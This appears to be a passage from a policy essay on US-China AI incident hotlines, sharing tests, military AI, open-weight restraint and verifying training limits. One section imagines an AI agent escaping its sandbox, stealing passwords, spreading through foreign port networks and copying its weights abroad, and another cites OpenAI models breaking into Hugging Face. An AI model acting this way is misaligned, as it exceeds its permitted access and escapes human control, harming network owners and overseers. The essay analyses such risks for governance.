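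| Human control of major military decisions | Write the rule into orders and build systems around it | Published doctrine, but not the software | Faster reactions in a war | Little, unless inspectors see command systems |
| Restraint on dangerous open-weight models | Stop developers publishing models that fail agreed tests | Every model that a developer publishes | Users and influence abroad | Tests for dangerous abilities |
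| Limits on training the most advanced systems | Declare chips and data centres, and stay under a limit | Large sites, but not yet what the chips are computing | Possibly a decisive lead | Details of chips, data centres and models |

### What crisis lines have achieved

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took many hours. The Soviet embassy handed its cables to a telegraph company's messenger and could only hope he went straight back to the office, as Ruhl recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). The United States proposed a direct line in December 1962, and a teletype link was running by the end of August 1963.

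*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) shows that the hotline could worsen a crisis as well as calm one. Neither government used it in the tense weeks before the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, but during the war they exchanged 20 messages on it while they worked towards a ceasefire. In one, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action, and President Lyndon Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. In 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger used the hotline to send Moscow a message "to keep up the pressure".

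An agreement on nuclear accidents, also from 1971, is a better model for AI. It named some situations in which Moscow and Washington would use the hotline, including missile launches that the other country might misread. Officials deciding whether to send a warning could therefore consult a text that both governments had already accepted. Washington and Beijing have published nothing like it for their alert channel.

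China has had a direct presidential line to Washington since 1998 and a defence line since 2008, but its leaders have often left American calls unanswered. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, go through the cases:

- After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days.
- After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador.
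- When Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, neither the US defence secretary nor the top American general could reach a Chinese counterpart.
- During the balloon incident of 2023, China's defence minister refused a call on the defence line.

Accounts of US-China communication in 2001 differ. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered, while Freeman and McFarland describe a slow reply to an ambassador.

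The defence line did work in the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared that Trump might attack before the American election and General Mark Milley used the line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland think China welcomed the call because it considered the danger imminent. They also report a common Chinese objection that crisis lines, like seatbelts for a speeding driver, make American forces bolder near China's coast. This objection is weaker for AI accidents, because a warning system gives an American company no freedom to operate near China.

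The Belgrade bombing is the closest parallel to an AI accident. The United States said it had hit the Chinese embassy by mistake, but many people in China did not believe it, and a working phone line could not provide evidence that it was a mistake.

### An AI agent loose in foreign networks

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent. At 2 p.m. on a winter Friday in Washington, or 3 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, the agent escapes its sandbox, steals passwords and starts spreading through the networks of Chinese ports. Part of this already happened inside the United States when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Sherman (2026) writes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese open model offered a means of defence in that incident.

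The company first has to notice the incident and tell its government. New York's AI safety law allows about 72 hours for such a report, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. By then the ports might have been at a standstill for days. Washington would need a separate rule requiring developers to report within an hour or two of their agent reaching foreign networks, and Beijing would need the same rule for Chinese developers.

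An American official then has to decide whether the event justifies a warning. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as one that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Nobody would know at three in the morning whether the port intrusion meets that standard. The governments should therefore allow a provisional notice that the sender can withdraw without embarrassment, because otherwise officials will wait until they are certain while the agent spreads.

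The existing defence line would be a poor way to send a warning, because officials have to arrange a call 48 hours in advance. Elmgren and Koh suggest connecting civilian agencies instead. The State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests models, would be on the American end. China's foreign ministry and internet regulator could receive the warning, so people who understand the technology would see it without waiting for a political leader to pass it down.

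The official on duty in Beijing may still lack authority to talk to Americans. Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese officials generally say nothing until the top leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days. They favour Ruhl's idea of a text channel on which a junior official can acknowledge a message without replying to it.

The Chinese technicians must then judge whether the American denial is true. A full list of the infected machines is more persuasive than a bare denial, because an attacker who sent one would lose access to the machines. The technicians can check the machines on the list and search for others that the Americans left out.

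To put invented numbers on this, suppose Beijing starts out believing there is a 20 percent chance that the intrusion is an accident. It thinks an honest government would send a complete list 90 percent of the time, and an attacker only 10 percent of the time. Once a complete list arrives, the chance of an accident is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

or about 69 percent. That might be enough to delay a reprisal while the technicians keep checking. If Beijing had received several accurate warnings about minor incidents over the previous year, it would start from a higher figure than 20 percent. This is a good reason to use the channel routinely, as Elmgren and Koh recommend.

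To stop the spread, the ports also need to know which software flaw the agent is using. American intelligence agencies may be using the same flaw, and American hospitals may not have fixed it yet. Officials who have never discussed whether to disclose such a flaw will argue about it for hours. They could agree in advance to share at once how to block the agent, then describe the flaw in full after a fixed number of days.

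American engineers might also want to enter the Chinese networks and delete the agent themselves. This would look like a second attack to the Chinese, so the two governments should agree that neither will enter the other's networks without permission, even to help.

The company can shut the model down if it runs in the company's own data centre and controls the Chinese machines remotely. If the model has copied its weights to a Chinese server, shutting down the company's machines won't stop it, and China now holds one of the most advanced American models. Chinese security officials would be tempted to keep a copy, and a promise to delete the weights would be almost impossible to verify. Washington would have to accept that loss and disclose it, even though American officials would be tempted to say nothing, because hiding it would leave the agent running.

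Sarah Godek and Elmgren propose in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two governments review each incident together afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. A review would show whether the first message about an incident was accurate, which would affect how much Beijing believed the next one.

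If a Chinese AI agent spread through American networks, the delay in getting approval would come before Beijing sent its first message. Washington could ask about the intrusion, but the record suggests it should not count on a quick answer. The channel can still help if only some warnings arrive, as long as American defenders never treat silence as proof that nothing is wrong or that China has attacked.

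### Sharing tests without sharing abilities

To exchange test methods, each government has to explain how it tests models for a danger such as help with hacking. The other can check the method by trying it on an open-weight model that both can download. If American and Chinese testers get very different results from the same model, one side has left something out or made a mistake. This check shows whether the shared method works, but not how a government treats its own secret models.

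A government could also learn from the other's methods and share nothing useful in return. That would be annoying but not very dangerous, as long as officials share only methods they would be willing to let the other country have anyway. The more serious concern is that a country could use a shared method to make its models stronger. Bucknall and colleagues divide the risks of working with a rival on AI safety into four kinds: advancing dangerous abilities everywhere, helping the rival catch up, revealing secrets about other technology, and giving the rival a chance to plant something harmful.

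Testing can help a rival catch up. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. Testers use such tricks to find out the most a model can do, so a country that shares its best tricks may improve the other country's models. A test that measures a dangerous ability precisely also gives someone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

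Because of these risks, Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder to share than written protocols, which mostly record what both countries already know. They also consider verification research one of the easier subjects. Some work on evaluations is still fairly safe, such as testing whether a model invents facts or whether a monitoring system detects an agent's misbehavior. Early experiments also suggest that testers can keep their questions private by running an evaluation in a sealed computing environment.

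McGuire cites the permissive action link, a lock for nuclear weapons, as a precedent. American officials could explain the basic design to Moscow in the early 1960s because early versions were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. A method for confining AI agents might be suitable for sharing for the same reason.

### Human control of military decisions

To keep people in charge of major military decisions, each government would have to put the rule in its orders, train officers to follow it and build its software to wait for a person's approval. Another country can read the published doctrine and watch exercises, but it can't see whether the software waits for approval. An engineer could also remove that step with an update minutes before a battle.

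A country would gain very little by breaking a rule that covered only the decision to start a war, but far more by breaking one that required a person to approve each target during a missile attack, when saving a few seconds per shot could decide the outcome. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is sceptical that AI will cause a nuclear war anytime soon. If that is right, a promise about nuclear launches would prevent little.

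Inspecting command systems would expose the information each military most needs to hide. A more modest check would help after an accident. Each military could keep a record of what its systems did and every day give the other a digital fingerprint of that record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. If a drone later killed someone, investigators could show that nobody had rewritten the record since the fingerprint was shared. The fingerprint would not prove that the original record was accurate.

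### China's record on arms control

The rule on military AI rests largely on a promise, so China's record of keeping earlier promises matters. The most serious recent dispute is over nuclear testing. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests, as Liang reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). A Chinese envoy said his country had "always adhered" to the nuclear powers' commitment to suspend testing, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

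The public data cannot confirm either account. The international monitoring network recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but it can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tons or more. Norwegian seismologists found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake. DiNanno said China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A cavity in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton test could look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

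The American case also has gaps. The State Department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention the alleged test, almost five years after it supposedly happened, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that an earlier report had raised concerns about Chinese testing without concluding that China had broken its commitments. When PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) appeared, no other government had confirmed the charge. The test ban treaty provides ways to investigate small explosions, but only once it enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

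American suspicions about Chinese biological research are older. The State Department's 2025 report said China's military was continuing to work, partly with AI, on biology and toxins with potential military uses, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* describes an earlier report that found China had failed to meet its commitments under the Biological Weapons Convention. Beijing denies having a biological weapons programme. The dispute has lasted for years because the convention has no inspectors.

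A 2026 disagreement over a missile test resembles the problem of AI warnings more closely. On 6 July, China test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine. An American official complained that China had not told every country concerned and had given the others "only two hours' notice at best", according to *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that China had never joined the code of conduct that Washington cited and had given notice as a gesture of goodwill, according to CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026). Both could be right, because a warning that China had no obligation to send could still have come too late to be of much use.

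This record supports neither Dodge and Hochberg's confidence that China would cheat on any AI agreement nor Beijing's claim that it has always complied. The disputes are mostly over commitments that were voluntary, vague or impossible to inspect. An agreement on AI warnings should therefore state who gets a warning, how soon and with what information. In 2009, China accepted a formal duty to notify Russia of missile launches, so it doesn't object to such terms in principle.

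Beijing may also accept some inspection. *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (CNA, 2026) reports that Chinese officials raised the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, including American national laboratories, during meetings in 2026. Guancha, a Chinese news site, stressed that the discussions were informal and did not amount to an agreement on inspections. Such visits would give both governments practice at giving a rival limited access.

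### Restraint on open-weight models

Each government could require its developers to test a model before publishing the weights, and to withhold them if the model would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. The testers would first have to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as a criminal would, because testing it with the safeguards in place would miss most of the danger.

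A breach would be easy to detect, because anyone could download the published model and test it, but nobody could undo the release. Arms control usually relies on inspectors catching a violation early enough for the other country to respond before it matters, which wouldn't be possible here. Both governments would have to rely on their shared interest in preventing terrorism, since a model able to help terrorists attack Shanghai could also help them attack Chicago.

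A government that broke the rule would win users for its companies, but its own hospitals and banks would face the same attackers as everyone else's. It might therefore cheat in small ways, by certifying a doubtful model as safe or by failing to guard weights it had promised to withhold. Comparing test results would make doubtful models harder to certify. To protect weights, Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards that companies could follow without revealing their own defences.

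Fairness may be harder to achieve than verification. China's leading developers publish most of their best models and American developers mostly don't, so the same rule would burden China more. The Center for American Progress cites a September post in which China's state broadcaster demanded that any American rules apply equally to American companies and asked for outside audits of those companies. Washington could offer to audit American companies' closed models and protect the weights from theft, both of which it has reason to do anyway.

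The American government currently does nearly the opposite. Its unpublished licensing system for new models exempts Chinese open-weight ones, according to the Center for American Progress. The White House reportedly considered acting against those models, but American technology companies objected. Any joint restraint would also only delay the danger, because developers in other countries will be able to train equally dangerous models as methods improve. The delay helps mainly if defenders use it to fix software and improve screening for pathogens.

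### How to verify a limit on training

A limit on training would require each government to keep its developers below an agreed amount of computing power, or to forbid certain kinds of training. Whoever cheated could gain enormously, because they might end up with the only system of its kind. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they are being used for and what else is inside the data centres.

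Chip accounting starts at the factories. Because few companies can make advanced AI chips, inspectors could record each chip's serial number when it leaves the plant and track it to a declared data centre. There, they would only need to check a random sample. If 1 percent of the chips recorded at a site were missing, checking 300 would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

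The method works only for chips on the list, and smuggled chips and those China makes for itself could stay off it. Suppose China had a million chips as powerful as the H200 and hid 1 percent of them. Those 10,000 chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed on 8-bit numbers, would perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. In five months they would reach 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run that American developers once had to report under Biden's AI order. They would use about 15 megawatts, too little to stand out among ordinary industrial buildings.

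American export controls make this problem worse, which is one way that maximum pressure conflicts directly with a training limit. A truthful Chinese declaration would reveal to BIS which smuggled chips had arrived and perhaps how. Beijing would be unlikely to provide one unless Washington promised not to use it to punish companies or tighten the controls.

Inspection of data centres is more mature. Satellites can spot very large sites, and inspectors can count machines, check power use and look for the fast connections between chips that training requires. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors could also learn about the hardware's weaknesses and the site's security. They compare the problem to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph one another's territory from the air with certified cameras of limited sharpness. The equivalent for AI would be instruments that both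 governments have examined and that reveal only what the agreement covers.

Counting chips doesn't show whether they are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. To find out, inspectors could have each chip regularly record a fingerprint of the model it is running. The developer would keep copies of the model from different stages of training and a log of the training data. Inspectors would then pick a few stretches of training at random, rerun them on computers that both governments trust, and check whether the results matched the records. This method would miss work on undeclared chips, and small differences in how chips round numbers can make the results look slightly wrong even when the developer has been honest.

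This monitoring is the least ready of the three methods. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues wrote that the technology for verifying computing use was at an early stage and would have to resist physical tampering. Other researchers that year proposed sealing a monitoring processor inside the same case as the AI chip. Such a device could enforce a limit automatically, but the millions of chips already in use don't have one, and replacing them would take years. Each government would also worry that the other had hidden a backdoor to fake its own compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the design openly and paying people to find flaws.

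A fixed limit on the computing power used to train models would weaken over time, even with perfect monitoring. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in two years developers could stay within the limit and train models that would take nine times the limit today. To prevent this, the governments would have to lower the limit every year or restrict research on more efficient training methods. Inspectors could not reliably verify a research restriction, because a few researchers can keep an idea to themselves.

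Washington and Beijing could start with joint research on verification, which wouldn't require either to accept a limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their instruments. Two years later their governments ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of tests. Research on AI verification reveals less about how to build strong models than most safety work does. Without it, neither government could responsibly sign a limit.

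### The case for a treaty on superintelligence

Some people want a binding treaty now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than humans. They expect such a system to kill everyone, whichever country builds it. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that covers every country and forbids further steps towards superintelligence, because they think any company or government that stops alone will lose to those that continue.

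If both governments believed this, a government that cheated would gain nothing by winning. Suppose a government thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad for it as victory would be good. It should stop racing once it puts the chance of catastrophe above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. A government that estimates 5 percent would race and one that estimates 20 percent would stop, so the treaty depends on the two governments agreeing about a probability that nobody can measure.

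MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings by Chinese experts, including one that AI could eventually cause human extinction. The warnings show that Chinese experts take the danger seriously, but they don't show that China's leaders would accept a treaty. Some people in the American AI industry also support slowing down. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to back international efforts to pace the development of automated AI research, though the letter did not say how. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

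To deal with hidden chips, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a threshold so low that nobody could run more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H200s would need about 500 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the 10,000 hidden chips could manage in five months, so small-scale cheating would achieve little by brute force. But inspectors would have to watch universities, hospitals and small companies as well as a few hundred giant data centres.

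Detecting violations would not be enough either. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to stop it. A treaty on superintelligence would need a penalty that governments would actually impose, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could mean bombing an illegal data centre. Between two nuclear powers, that threat is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous.

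In their Brookings proposal, MacCarthy and Schonander reject even shared norms as a goal for the current talks. That may be right for the next meeting, but it doesn't address the argument that voluntary exchanges cannot stop a race. A treaty would have to wait until compliance can be verified and leaders want a treaty.
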